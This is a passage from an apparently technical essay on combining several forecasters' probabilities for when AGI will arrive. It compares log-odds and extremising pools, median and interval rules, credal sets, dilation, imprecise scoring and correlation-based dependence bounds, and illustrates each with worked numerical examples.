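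Their rule adds the two forecasters' log-odds, multiplies the total by 0.585 and converts the result back into a probability. The log-odds of a probability x are the natural logarithm of x ÷ (1 − x). For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool does the same but multiplies by 0.5, so their rule is a logarithmic pool whose weights sum to 1.17 instead of 1. For A's forecast of 0.70 and B's of 0.60, their rule gives 0.68 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.65.

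If the forecasters' signals are independent given the condition, this rule has a worst-case regret of 0.0255, according to a numerical search. No rule can get below 0.0234, and simple averaging has a worst-case regret of 0.0625 in the same setting. But the rule pools two copies of A's 0.70 into 0.73, a mild case of false narrowing. It also treats 0.5 as the neutral point, so if two forecasters know nothing and both repeat a prior of 0.10, the pooled probability is 0.07.

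Without the independence assumption, the lowest achievable worst-case regret returns to 0.25. Chen and colleagues show that this remains true even if the pooler knows how often each forecaster gives each possible forecast, so knowing these frequencies would not remove the XOR problem.

### Informational substitutes

A pooler might rule out XOR without assuming independence. Signals are informational substitutes if each further signal is worth less the more signals one already has. To make this exact, let v(S) be the reduction in expected squared error, compared with repeating the prior, from seeing the signals of a group S. Signals are weak substitutes if, for every group S contained in a larger group T, and every forecaster i outside T,

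v(S with i) − v(S) ≥ v(T with i) − v(T)

Two forecasters who have read the same report and nothing else satisfy this condition, because the second adds nothing to the first. The XOR forecasters violate it, because the second signal is worth nothing alone but 0.25 to someone who has the first.

If signals are weak substitutes, following one of the n forecasters at random achieves, on average, at least 1/n of the omniscient forecaster's improvement over the prior. When forecasters are added one at a time, each signal improves the forecast by no more than it would alone. The improvements from the individual signals therefore add up to at least the improvement from all the signals together, so their average is at least 1/n of it.

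No rule can guarantee more. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) show this in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* with a method that cryptographers use to divide a secret. With three forecasters, the adversary picks a number from one to three at random and announces it. Any group of that many forecasters can together work out the outcome, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. If the number is two, for example, each forecaster knows one point on a hidden line, and the outcome depends on the line's height at zero. Any two forecasters can find that height by combining their points, but one forecaster can't find it alone.

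A single forecaster learns the outcome a third of the time, two together learn it two thirds of the time, and all three together always learn it. Each additional forecaster therefore adds a third, which satisfies the definition of weak substitutes. But two thirds of the time all three forecasters repeat the prior, so the pooler learns nothing from them. The weak substitutes condition therefore still allows XOR-like cases, as long as the adversary mixes them with easier ones.

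Neyman and Roughgarden propose a stronger condition, projective substitutes. If two groups of forecasters both learn a further signal, the first group must on average predict the second group's new belief at least as well as it predicted the old one. Weak substitutes require this only when the second group contains the first. The hidden line fails the stronger condition. At the start, two forecasters with one point each can predict each other's beliefs perfectly, because both will repeat the prior. If the first forecaster's point becomes public, the second can work out the outcome but the first can't, so the first can no longer predict the second's belief.

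The table shows the share of the attainable improvement that each approach guarantees, according to Neyman and Roughgarden. The guarantee for the random forecaster requires only weak substitutes, and the others require projective substitutes.

| | 2 forecasters | 3 forecasters | 5 forecasters | 7 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forecaster | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.143 |
| Averaging | 0.706 | 0.520 | 0.336 | 0.248 |
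| Upper limit for any rule without the prior | 0.706 | 0.556 | 0.360 | 0.265 |
| Averaging, then moving away from a known prior | 0.760 | 0.596 | 0.412 | 0.314 |

Suppose that repeating the prior gives a mean squared error of 100 and that full information would reduce it to 40. With three forecasters, picking one at random guarantees an error of at most 80, averaging them guarantees at most 69, and averaging them and then moving the result away from the prior guarantees at most 64. As the panel grows, each rule guarantees a smaller share of the possible reduction in error, because a forecaster with full information can gain more from each new signal than the pooler can be sure of gaining.

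These figures give good support to averaging, since a pooler who doesn't know the prior can improve very little on averaging's guarantee. But nobody can check whether AGI forecasters' signals are projective substitutes. The condition is plausible for two people who have read the same benchmark results, though less so for an expert on chip supply and an expert on algorithms, whose knowledge could be much more informative when combined.

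### Why a cautious criterion can favour a bolder forecast

The last row of the table uses a rule that moves the average further from the prior:

pooled forecast = prior + d × (average forecast − prior)

Forecasters call this extremising. Setting d = 1 leaves the average unchanged. The formula in Neyman and Roughgarden gives d = 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.42 for three, and d approaches 1.73 as the panel grows. In the running example, the prior probability of arrival by 2035 is 0.25 and the average forecast is 0.50, so the rule for three forecasters gives 0.25 + 1.42 × 0.25, or about 0.60.

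Planning for the worst case can make a forecast more confident, because underconfidence also adds to regret. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two people each see a different toss, and both tosses land heads. Each person should now put the chance of heads at two thirds. Someone who has seen both tosses should put it at three quarters, so the average of the two forecasts is too close to the prior of one half.

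The choice of d is a compromise between extreme kinds of dependence. Suppose three forecasters predict the sum of their signals, which are either identical or independent. If the signals are identical, averaging achieves all of the attainable improvement and extremising by 1.42 achieves 83% of it. If they are independent, averaging achieves 56% and extremising achieves 72%. Extremising therefore has the better worst case, at 72% compared with 56% for averaging.

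So the rule isn't conservative in the earlier sense, and it fails the duplicate test. Three copies of A's forecast average 0.70, and extremising raises that to 0.89 without new evidence. Anyone worried mainly that AGI forecasters have all relied on one report should find that unacceptable. The rule suits someone who minds missing real agreement as much as being misled by false agreement.

It also needs a prior that the forecasters share, and the choice of prior determines which way the forecast moves. With a prior of 0.60 instead of 0.25, the same average of 0.50 would become 0.46. The formula's output can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the prior gave "later or never" 0.40 and the forecasters' average were 0.02, the formula would return a negative probability.

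### Medians and intervals

Many AGI forecasters publish only a median date or an interval, which hides much of what they believe. Someone who gives AGI a 51% chance of arriving in 2032 and otherwise expects it after 2090 has the same median as someone who is certain of 2032. In *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, Song, Wang and Kong (2026) work out the best rules for pooling such reports. They assume that the outcome lies in a known range, that the signals are weak substitutes and that the pooler wants a single number with a small squared error.

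For medians, the best rule is

pooled value = midpoint of the range + (average median − midpoint) ÷ n

With three or more forecasters, the rule therefore puts most of the weight on the midpoint of the range, which doesn't depend on their forecasts. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret is 0.25 − 1/(4n²), or 0.222 for three forecasters. Always answering with the midpoint gives 0.25, so using the medians reduces the worst-case regret only slightly. A simple average of the medians gives 0.333, which is worse than ignoring them.

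Song and colleagues find that when forecasters report central intervals, which leave equal probabilities on each side, the best rule shrinks the average of the interval midpoints towards the midpoint of the range. But if n forecasters report intervals with a coverage of 1/√n or more, no rule has a lower worst-case regret than always answering with the midpoint of the range. This threshold is 71% for two forecasters and falls as the panel grows, so the rule gives 80% intervals no weight for any panel of two or more.

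If a yes-or-no question is coded as 1 or 0, anyone whose probability is between 10% and 90% has to report an 80% interval from 0 to 1, so the pooler can't distinguish a forecaster at 15% from one at 85%. But very narrow intervals show only which side of 50% a forecaster is on, not how strong her evidence is. For three forecasters, the best coverage is about 30%.

The weights can also change abruptly when a forecaster is added. With three forecasters and 50% intervals, the best rule is a plain average of the interval midpoints with no shrinkage. With four, every weight gives the same guarantee, and with five, the best rule discards the intervals. Few people would ignore a panel's forecasts because it had gained a fifth member. Song and colleagues have not tested the rules on data and acknowledge that other rules may do better in particular cases.

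### What the median rule does to AGI dates

In the running example, A's and B's medians fall in 2031–2035 and C's falls in 2036–2050. Suppose they are 2032, 2034 and 2046, which average 2037.3. The rule needs a range, and the table shows how much the choice of range matters if it begins in 2027.

| End of the range | Midpoint | Pooled date |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 2043.5 | 2041.4 |
| 2100 | 2063.5 | 2054.8 |
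| 2200 | 2113.5 | 2088.1 |

Each year added to the end of the range delays the pooled date by four months. With a range ending in 2100, the pooled date is almost nine years later than the median of C, the sceptic. No fact about AI determines whether the range should end in 2060 or 2200.

Part of the delay is reasonable because the rule estimates a mean, and very late dates often make the mean of an AGI forecast later than its median. But the rule doesn't base the delay on those late dates, since it would move the estimate earlier by the same amount if the medians were close to the end of the range.

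Perversely, the pooled date also moves further from the forecasters' date as more of them agree on it. If two forecasters both say 2032 and the range ends in 2100, the pooled date is 2048. If ten forecasters all say 2032, it is 2060. This happens because the adversary can hide more from the pooler in a larger panel.

In the proof's worst cases, the outcome lies at one end of the range or the other. For AGI, that means arrival in either 2027 or 2100 and at no time in between. Someone who thinks current methods will either produce AGI soon or lead nowhere for generations holds roughly this view. A pooler who could rule it out might not need to shrink so far.

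"Never" is a harder problem, because it isn't a number, and a range that includes it has no midpoint. The pooler could count it as 2100, but she would then be averaging real dates with one she had made up. She could instead ask only when AGI would arrive if it ever did, but that would discard everything the forecasters know about whether it will. Or she could pool the probability of arrival by a given year, which always lies between 0 and 1, so she wouldn't have to choose a range. She would still have to choose the year, and shrinking towards 0.5 makes little sense for several years at once. Always answering 0.5 would give the same probability for 2030 and 2050, which implies that AGI can't arrive between them.

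Extremising and the median rule adjust the average in opposite directions. If the forecasters' means were 2032, 2034 and 2046, and they had started from a prior with a mean of 2050, extremising would move the average from 2037 to 2032. The median rule would move it to 2055 with a range ending in 2100. Each rule has a proof, but nobody can check the proofs' assumptions for AGI, so neither proof is a good reason to adjust a published date.

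### Calibrated forecasters

In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) assume only that each forecaster is calibrated. They show that the pattern of forecasts across several people can contain more information than any one of them has. In their example, two forecasters predict rain over three periods of equal length. The first gives rain a probability of 1/3 in the first two periods and 2/3 in the last. The second gives it 2/3 in the first period and 1/3 in the other two.

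Since both forecasters are calibrated, it must rain on two thirds of the days in the first period and two thirds in the last. The first forecaster's 1/3 has to be right on average over the first two periods, so it can never rain in the middle one. Both forecasters say 1/3 in that period, so averaging would also give 1/3, when the right answer is zero.

Calibration usually leaves several possibilities open. Guo and colleagues choose the decision rule with the best guaranteed payoff across all of them. This rule does at least as well as following the best single forecaster. They show that a pooler can learn it from the forecasts alone.

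This approach is hard to apply to AGI because the pooler has to see many rounds of forecasts to learn how often each combination occurs. She could not learn that from a single day on which both forecasters said 1/3. AGI forecasters revise their dates, but all their revisions concern one event, and nobody knows whether the forecasters are calibrated about it.

### Asking another question

All the limits so far apply to a pooler who has only the forecasts. Asking one forecaster to predict another's report can reveal what they have in common. Frongillo and colleagues work out how much such questions can help when the outcome is a sum of independent pieces of information, each known to some of the forecasters. If the pooler gets answers to d well-chosen questions from a panel of n, she can be sure of missing at most a share 1 − d/n of the attainable improvement, and no better guarantee is possible.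 With ten forecasters, five such questions halve the possible loss, and ten remove it.

Ten questions is only one per forecaster, so the gain comes from asking different questions, not more of them. Some forecasters must predict what others will report, or what others expect still others to report, and the chain may run through the whole panel. Few people could confidently answer such a question about AGI. Shorter chains can still work if the pooler asks more questions. In a large panel of n forecasters, the loss nearly vanishes once each question can involve many more than √n of them.

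These questions wouldn't help in the XOR example, because each forecaster would correctly predict that the other will say 0.5. Such cases can't arise under the assumption that the pieces of information add up.

A pooler can score forecasters' predictions of each other's forecasts as soon as those forecasts come out, without waiting for AGI. Neyman and Roughgarden make a similar point about a scheme that scores teams on how well they predict the pooler's final belief, which they find particularly useful when the outcome is far in the future. But the pooler has to ask for these predictions before the forecasters publish, because once A has read B's forecast, her prediction of it no longer shows what evidence they shared.

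## Reporting a set of distributions instead of one

The rules so far produce one distribution or one date, and most of them need weights, a prior or a range that the pooler has little evidence for. The result also hides disagreement. A reader who sees a pooled probability of 0.50 for AGI by 2035 can't tell whether every forecaster said 0.50 or, as in the running example, they said 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20. Some philosophers and statisticians would instead report a set of probability distributions, called a credal set.

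### Credal sets and envelopes

The simplest credal set for the example contains only the forecasts of A, B and C. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, trace the idea back at least to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713. In the example, AGI arriving by 2035 has a lower probability of 0.20 and an upper probability of 0.70, so AGI not arriving by then has a lower probability of 0.30 and an upper probability of 0.80.

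Each forecaster's probabilities of arrival by successive dates form a rising curve. The envelope is the band between the lowest and highest curves.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Forecaster B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Forecaster C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Envelope | 0.05–0.40 | 0.20–0.70 | 0.60–0.90 |

The envelope contains less information than the set of distributions. A curve that gives AGI a probability of 0.05 by 2030 and 0.70 by 2035 stays inside the envelope, but it puts 0.65 on 2031–2035, and no forecaster gave that range more than 0.30. A pooler who publishes a chart of the envelope should therefore also list the lower and upper probabilities for each date range.

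Elkin and Wheeler interpret the two numbers as prices. Suppose a contract pays €1 if AGI arrives by 2035. A would pay up to 70 cents for it and C only 20. When they learn each other's price, A has reason to think she may be paying too much, and C has reason to think she may be selling too cheaply. If neither has an advantage over the other, both should buy only below 20 cents, sell only above 70, and do neither in between.

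Many writers also add every weighted average of the forecasts to the set. Stewart and Ojea Quintana define their pool this way in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, so it contains the linear pool for every choice of weights. Their reason comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued that each average is a potential compromise and that people suspending judgement shouldn't rule out any compromise. Adding the averages doesn't change the lower or upper probability of any event.

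Including averages of the forecasters' distributions in the set adds beliefs that none of the forecasters holds. In Elkin and Wheeler's example, one meteorologist gives rain a probability of 0.40 and heads on a biased coin 0.20, while another gives rain 0.55 and heads 0.60. Both consider the coin irrelevant to the weather. Under the average of their distributions, the probability of rain is 0.475, but it rises to 0.51 if the coin lands heads, because the second meteorologist gives both heads and rain higher probabilities. Someone who adopted the average would therefore pay to see the coin before forecasting the weather. For this reason, Elkin and Wheeler allow sets that leave out the averages.

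Another of their examples shows that disagreement can be a good reason to stop treating two things as unrelated. Two urns hold the same mix of red and white balls, 99 of one colour and one of the other. One person believes that most are red and the other that most are white. Each at first thinks that a ball from the first urn would tell her nothing about the second, because she is already sure what is in both. Once they discover their disagreement, a red ball from the first urn is strong evidence that the second is mostly red too. AGI forecasters are in a similar position if a single dispute, such as whether current training methods will keep working, explains their disagreements about both benchmarks and dates.

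### The case for publishing a set

Duplicate forecasts do not change a credal set, but they can change the result of either averaging rule. Ten copies of A alongside B and C moved the linear pool's probability of arrival by 2035 from 0.50 to 0.65, while the set's range stayed at 0.20–0.70. A blurred copy of A usually does not change the range either, because it tends to fall between existing forecasts.

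The pooler also doesn't have to justify a choice of weights. Grouping the forecasters in different ways gave linear pools of 0.425, 0.525 and 0.55. A set that includes the weighted averages of their forecasts contains all three, so she doesn't have to decide how to group them.

Sets also avoid the conflict between merging dates and updating on news. The linear pool is consistent only when merging dates, and the logarithmic pool only when updating. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that their sets are consistent in both cases if everyone agrees on how strongly the news supports each date. They also prove that if all the forecasters give the same forecast, pooling leaves it unchanged.

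For example, if 2030 ends without AGI, the range of probabilities for AGI by 2035 becomes 0.16–0.50 whether we update before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 0.36 or 0.33 depending on the order, and both fall within that range.

Levi also distinguished the consensus people start an inquiry with from the consensus they may reach by the end of it. He held that at the start they should keep only what they already agree on. A, B and C agree that the probability of AGI by 2035 is at least 0.20 and at most 0.70, but none of them believes it is 0.50. On this view, adopting 0.50 would be a compromise, like accepting the result of a vote. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reject what the statistician Peter Walley called the "Bayesian dogma of precision", the assumption that a rational opinion must be a single distribution.

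The argument also has a practical version. In work on expert disagreement and precaution, Elkin considers the objection that combined expert probabilities tend to give policymakers more precision than the evidence warrants. He replies that this objection does not apply to a pooling rule based on a broader conception of probability.

### What the envelope leaves out

The width of the envelope does not measure uncertainty about dependence. If A, B and C have independent evidence, the right combination is the independence product, which gives 0.43 by 2030, 0.86 by 2035 and 0.97 by 2050, all above the envelope.

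The mistake is clearest when forecasters agree. If two people both submit A's forecast, the envelope is a single curve with a probability of 0.70 by 2035. This is the right answer if they have the same evidence, but if their evidence is independent, the right answer is 0.94. The envelope excludes 0.94 even if the pooler has no idea which is true.

Elkin and Wheeler defend keeping the pooled probability within the range of the individual forecasts. They discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is correct and becomes more confident after hearing that a colleague is 96% confident. They call this unreasonable, since the colleague is slightly more worried about an error than the first doctor is. But if the two doctors had started from even odds and checked the dose by unrelated methods, the colleague's slightly weaker evidence would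 still raise the combined probability to about 0.999.

The disagreement comes from their definition of peers as people with the same evidence, expertise and powers of reasoning. If peers share all of these, there is no reason for the pooled forecast to fall outside the range of their individual forecasts. AGI forecasters might meet or nearly meet that definition, but a pooler who assumes they do has no data to support that assumption about their dependence.

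Stewart and Ojea Quintana acknowledge a related limitation. Suppose A alone learns something that is four times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. Her probability rises from 0.70 to 0.90, and the range becomes 0.20–0.90. If all three had learned it, the range would be 0.50–0.90. They consider this a good feature because information that only one person has is not yet common ground. That is reasonable for a group starting an investigation together, but a pooler who wants the best estimate of a date would want A's discovery to count for more, since C's lower figure doesn't take it into account.

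The envelope describes the forecasters' opinions. Someone worried about dependence needs the set of conclusions those opinions could support, given the different ways the evidence might overlap. For arrival by 2035, that set includes 0.20, if C has seen all the evidence, and 0.857, if nobody's evidence overlaps. It also includes 0.60, which is the right combination if B copied A and C's evidence is separate. That figure is inside the envelope, but the same combination puts 0.36 on 2031–2035, more than any of the three forecasters did.

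Without some limit on the dependence between forecasters, the pooled probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose we add the XOR example to what A and B already know. A learns which chip design the companies will use and B learns the training method. Neither fact alone is evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2035, so their published forecasts stay the same, but together A and B now know the answer. The same construction works for any panel of two or more whose forecasts are strictly between 0 and 1. A range of 0 to 1 would be useless, so the pooler needs a dependence bound, a stated limit on how far the signals may depart from independence.

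If one forecaster has seen everything the others have seen and has used it well, the envelope is guaranteed to contain the right answer, even if the pooler doesn't know who that forecaster is.

### Outliers and larger panels

A single extreme forecaster can set one end of the envelope. If a fourth forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 0.01, the range widens from 0.20–0.70 to 0.01–0.70, and her forecast would have the same effect on that range in a panel of a thousand. In the linear pool, her influence would shrink as the panel grew.

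The usual reply is to choose carefully which forecasters to include. Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that we may not want to seek consensus with everybody, and Elkin and Wheeler think that a lone dissenter among ten peers may sometimes do best to adopt the view of the other nine. But choosing whom to include requires a cruder version of the judgement about weights, because each forecaster either fixes the range or has no effect on it.

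Dropping the lowest and highest forecasts before reporting the range is no better. It removes C, the only sceptic, and leaves only B's 0.60. With ten copies of A alongside B and C, it removes C and one copy of A, which leaves 0.60–0.70. The set no longer passes the duplicate test, because the copies have changed the result.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana quote a related objection from Robert Nau, that adding opinions can only make such a set larger, whereas a bigger panel should at least sometimes give a more precise answer. They reply that we should expect this when looking for common ground, since larger groups have less of it. They think uncertainty should shrink through inquiry, which they distinguish from pooling.

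Shared evidence can narrow a set. If all three forecasters see evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't, the range of 0.20–0.70 becomes 0.71–0.96, about half as wide. Stewart and Nielsen (2018) show that, in at least some cases, evidence shrinks a set of probabilities towards a single probability.

But the reply doesn't answer Nau's objection when forecasters have worked separately. If ten research groups with unrelated methods all put the probability of AGI by 2035 between 0.65 and 0.70, they have already done the inquiry, and their agreement is evidence. Yet the set is the same as it would be if ten people had read one report and given those forecasts, because agreement doesn't change the set, whether it comes from duplication or independent corroboration.

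### When new evidence widens the range

Evidence can also make a set less precise, in some cases no matter what the result is. Philosophers call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in 1993.

Suppose two forecasters both give AGI by 2035 a probability of 0.50, and an AI system is about to take a new test. The first thinks a high score has a probability of 0.8 if AGI will arrive by 2035 and 0.2 if it won't. The second thinks the companies have been training for the test instead of making real progress, and puts the probabilities at 0.2 if AGI will arrive by 2035 and 0.8 if it won't. Both therefore give a high score a probability of 0.50.

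| Test result | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High score | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20–0.80 |
| Low score | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20–0.80 |

The range will be 0.20–0.80 tomorrow whatever happens, so it seems odd to report exactly 0.50 today. This can't happen with a single distribution, because the average of its possible updated probabilities has to equal the current probability.

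One can reply that the forecasters disagreed all along about what the test means, and the result only makes that disagreement affect their forecasts of the date. The linear pool stays at 0.50 after either score, so a reader would think the test was uninformative when both forecasters found it very informative. For AGI, where people draw opposite conclusions from the same benchmark, I would count dilation as a reason to show the disagreement, though the 0.50 reported before the test was misleadingly precise.

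Stewart and Ojea Quintana argue that dilation happens in the short run and that further evidence generally reduces imprecision. It is hard to say how long the short run might last for AGI forecasts.

### Choosing an action

A set of distributions may not determine which action is best. Suppose AGI by 2035 would cost an unprepared organisation €10 million. Full preparation costs €3 million and prevents the whole loss. Half preparation costs €1.6 million and prevents half the loss. The table gives the expected cost in millions of euros under each forecast.

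| | C's forecast (0.20) | B's forecast (0.60) | A's forecast (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Half preparation | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Full preparation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, compare three decision rules for sets:

- E-admissibility, which is Levi's rule, keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Here it keeps no preparation and full preparation.
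- Maximality, which Walley favoured, rejects an option only if some other single option is better under every distribution. It keeps all three options, because half preparation beats full preparation under C's forecast and beats no preparation under A's.
- Γ-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. It selects full preparation, which never costs more than 3.0.

Γ-maximin gives an answer except when options tie, but the answer often depends on a single forecaster. In this example, only A's 0.70 matters for the cost of doing nothing. If full preparation cost €6.5 million, the rule would select half preparation for this panel. But if a new forecaster gave AGI by 2035 a probability of 0.99, the rule would select full preparation, however many others disagreed.

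Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that no decision rule for sets of distributions is satisfactory. His argument uses two bets, offered one after the other. In a version about AGI, the first bet loses €10 if AGI arrives by 2035 and wins €15 otherwise. The second is the same bet with the payoffs reversed. Anyone who takes both makes €5 whatever happens, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

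Under C's forecast, the first bet is worth €10 and the second −€5. Under A's, they are worth −€2.50 and €7.50. If someone has both forecasts in her set, E-admissibility allows her to refuse either bet, and Γ-maximin requires her to refuse both if she considers each by itself. By refusing both, she gives up the certain gain of €5 she would get from taking them together.

Defenders of sets can reply that she should choose between plans. Taking both bets is better than refusing both under every distribution, so E-admissibility rules out the plan of refusing both. But she has to stick to her plan, because if she refuses the first bet, the rule will again let her refuse the second. Γ-maximin does better here if she looks ahead. Once she has taken the first bet, taking the second guarantees €5, while refusing it leaves an expected loss of €2.50 under A's forecast. She can therefore foresee that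 she will take both.

Looking ahead is less helpful when a set dilates. In the test example, a contract that pays €1 if AGI arrives by 2035 is worth 50 cents to both forecasters before the test result, so someone using Γ-maximin would buy it for 40 cents. After either result, its lowest expected value is 20 cents, so she would refuse to buy it at that price. She might reasonably prefer to decide without seeing the result, even if seeing it were free. People planning for AGI would normally want more evidence before deciding, so this seems to me a more serious problem than Elga's bets.

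### Scoring imprecise forecasts

Proper scoring rules are designed for single probabilities. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that the classical rules can't account for the additional uncertainty of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50–70%. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest report gets the best expected score. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities.

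Under squared loss, a forecast of x has a loss of (1 − x)² if AGI arrives by the given date and x² if it doesn't. Suppose we extend this rule to ranges, so that a report of 0.20–0.70 has a loss of 0.30 if AGI arrives by then and 0.25 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 0.20–0.70 could report 0.48 instead, for a loss of about 0.27 or 0.23. In either case, she does better by reporting a single probability instead of the range she believes.

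If we reduced the loss for reporting the range to 0.20 in either outcome, someone who believes exactly 0.50 would do better by pretending to be imprecise, because reporting 0.50 has an expected loss of 0.25. No pair of losses for the range avoids both problems. If the losses are high enough that no precise forecaster would expect to do better by reporting the range, some precise forecast does at least as well as the range in either outcome.

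The philosopher Jim Joyce held both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that a set of probabilities can represent rational belief. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalise the theorem and use it to argue that he must give up one of these claims.

Schervish and colleagues found a partial way around the theorem. They ask which precise forecasts someone with a credal set would be willing to submit under an ordinary strictly proper score. Under E-admissibility, she would be willing to submit any probability in her set and no others, even if the set has gaps. If her set contains only A, B and C, she would be willing to submit only 0.20, 0.60 or 0.70 for arrival by 2035. Under maximality, she would be willing to submit anything from 0.20 to 0.70.

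The method extends to whole distributions over dates. The pooler scores the forecasts for arrival by each of many dates and adds up the scores, with weights that keep the total finite. The E-admissible forecasts then recover the full set of cumulative curves. However, someone can be scored against the outcome only on the forecast she submits, so the method doesn't reward her for listing the others honestly.

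The probabilities Γ-maximin selects retain very little information about the set. With squared loss, it selects the probability in the range closest to 0.5. Applied to one date at a time in the example, it gives 0.40 by 2030, 0.50 by 2035 and 0.60 by 2050. These figures imply a probability of 0.10 for 2031–2035, lower than any forecaster gave. The result also depends on the scoring rule. Schervish and colleagues describe another strictly proper score whose neutral point is 0.577 instead of 0.5, and using it would change the 2035 figure accordingly.

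Because ranges lack a proper score, a pooler of AGI forecasts can't use ordinary scores on past questions to compare people who publish ranges with people who publish single probabilities. The outcome can't show whether a range was right either, since a range of 0.20–0.70 for AGI by 2035 is compatible with AGI arriving by then or not.

### Climate tipping points

Climate scientists have used imprecise probabilities for a problem that resembles AGI forecasting: the events are rare, there is no track record, and the experts form a small community. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists for probability intervals on five major changes under different amounts of warming. The changes were a reorganisation of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West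 Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift in the El Niño cycle.

The answers showed large uncertainty, but they still supported useful lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes. The study's lower bound was 0.16 for warming of 2–4°C above the level in 2000, and 0.56 for warming above 4°C. A government that would act on a 10% risk wouldn't need a more precise estimate in either case.

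A lower bound on the probability of "at least one" event is also fairly easy to defend when nobody knows how the events are related, because that probability can't be lower than the probability of the most likely one. But the bound doesn't account for dependence between the scientists, who may have relied on the same climate models.

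## Reporting a range of dependence assumptions

An envelope of opinions leaves out conclusions that the forecasts could support when combined. A pooler can cover some of these without deciding how the evidence actually overlaps. She chooses several assumptions about the overlap, calculates the pooled distribution under each, and publishes each result with its assumption.

The table reports a range of dependence assumptions for the running example. A forecaster whose evidence is a "blurred version" of someone else's adds no information to the original.

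| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three have separate evidence | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| B has a blurred version of A's evidence, C's is separate | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| A has a blurred version of B's evidence, C's is separate | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| C has a blurred version of A's and B's evidence, which is separate | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| C has seen everything | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

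Accounting for overlap doesn't always lower the pooled probability of AGI by 2035. If C's scepticism comes from evidence that A and B have already taken into account, the independence product counts that evidence twice, and the correct pooled probability is 0.91 instead of 0.86.

A list like this is easy to understand, but it can't cover every possibility for a larger panel. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten forecasters into groups that share evidence, not counting cases of partial overlap. Most poolers will therefore want to describe the dependence with a single number and vary it.

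### Sweeping the correlation

The simplest number to vary is the correlation between forecasters' errors. If n forecasters' central dates each err by a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average date errs by

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n]

The table applies this to ten forecasters who each err by 6 years and whose dates average 2040. The intervals assume normally distributed errors.

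| Correlation | Standard deviation of the average's error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 years | 2036–2044 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 years | 2035–2045 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 years | 2031–2049 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 years | 2029–2051 |
| 1 | 6.0 years | 2028–2052 |

The error grows fastest when the correlation is near zero. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.7 years to the error, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.3. With a hundred forecasters, a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the error, from 0.6 years to 2.0. A pooler who is sure that the forecasters share a lot of evidence therefore doesn't need to know exactly how much, but one who wrongly assumes they share none can greatly understate the error.

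Magnus and Vasnev (2021), in *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast*, use the effect of correlation to explain why central banks' forecasts are so often misleadingly precise. For the Bank of Japan, they find that reasonable confidence bands usually require a correlation above 0.7.

They also find that, in the typical case of three or more forecasts, the estimated variance of the combination grows without limit as the assumed correlation rises. In the table, the combined error stops at 6 years because the example fixes each forecaster's error in advance. A pooler who doesn't know that error might try to estimate it from the spread of the forecasters' dates. But the spread reflects only the part of the errors that the forecasters don't share, so they can agree closely and still all be far off. The variance of their dates is about σ²(1 − ρ). If ten dates have a standard deviation of 6 years,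 the implied error of their average is 1.9 years at a correlation of 0, 6.3 at 0.5 and 18 at 0.9.

Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2020), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that policymakers should treat a combined forecast as being as uncertain as a typical forecaster picked at random. They split that uncertainty into the disagreement among forecasters and the volatility of a shock common to all of them. At a correlation of 0.5, each of the ten forecasters has a variance of 36, half of which is common to all ten. Averaging leaves the common 18 unchanged and reduces the other 18 to 1.8, for a total variance of 19.8 and the standard deviation of 4.4 years in the table. Lahiri and colleagues would instead report 6 years, the standard deviation of a single forecaster. Nobody has seen the outcomes needed to estimate the common part for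 AGI.

### A bound on dependence

A correlation sweep works for central dates with normal errors, but not for distributions that include "never". Levy and Razin instead limit how far the joint distribution of the forecasters' signals can depart from independence. For a single question, their bound a, which is at least 1, requires that for every date range t and every combination of signals

1/a ≤ P(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ | t) ÷ [P(s₁ | t) × P(s₂ | t) × … × P(sₙ | t)] ≤ a

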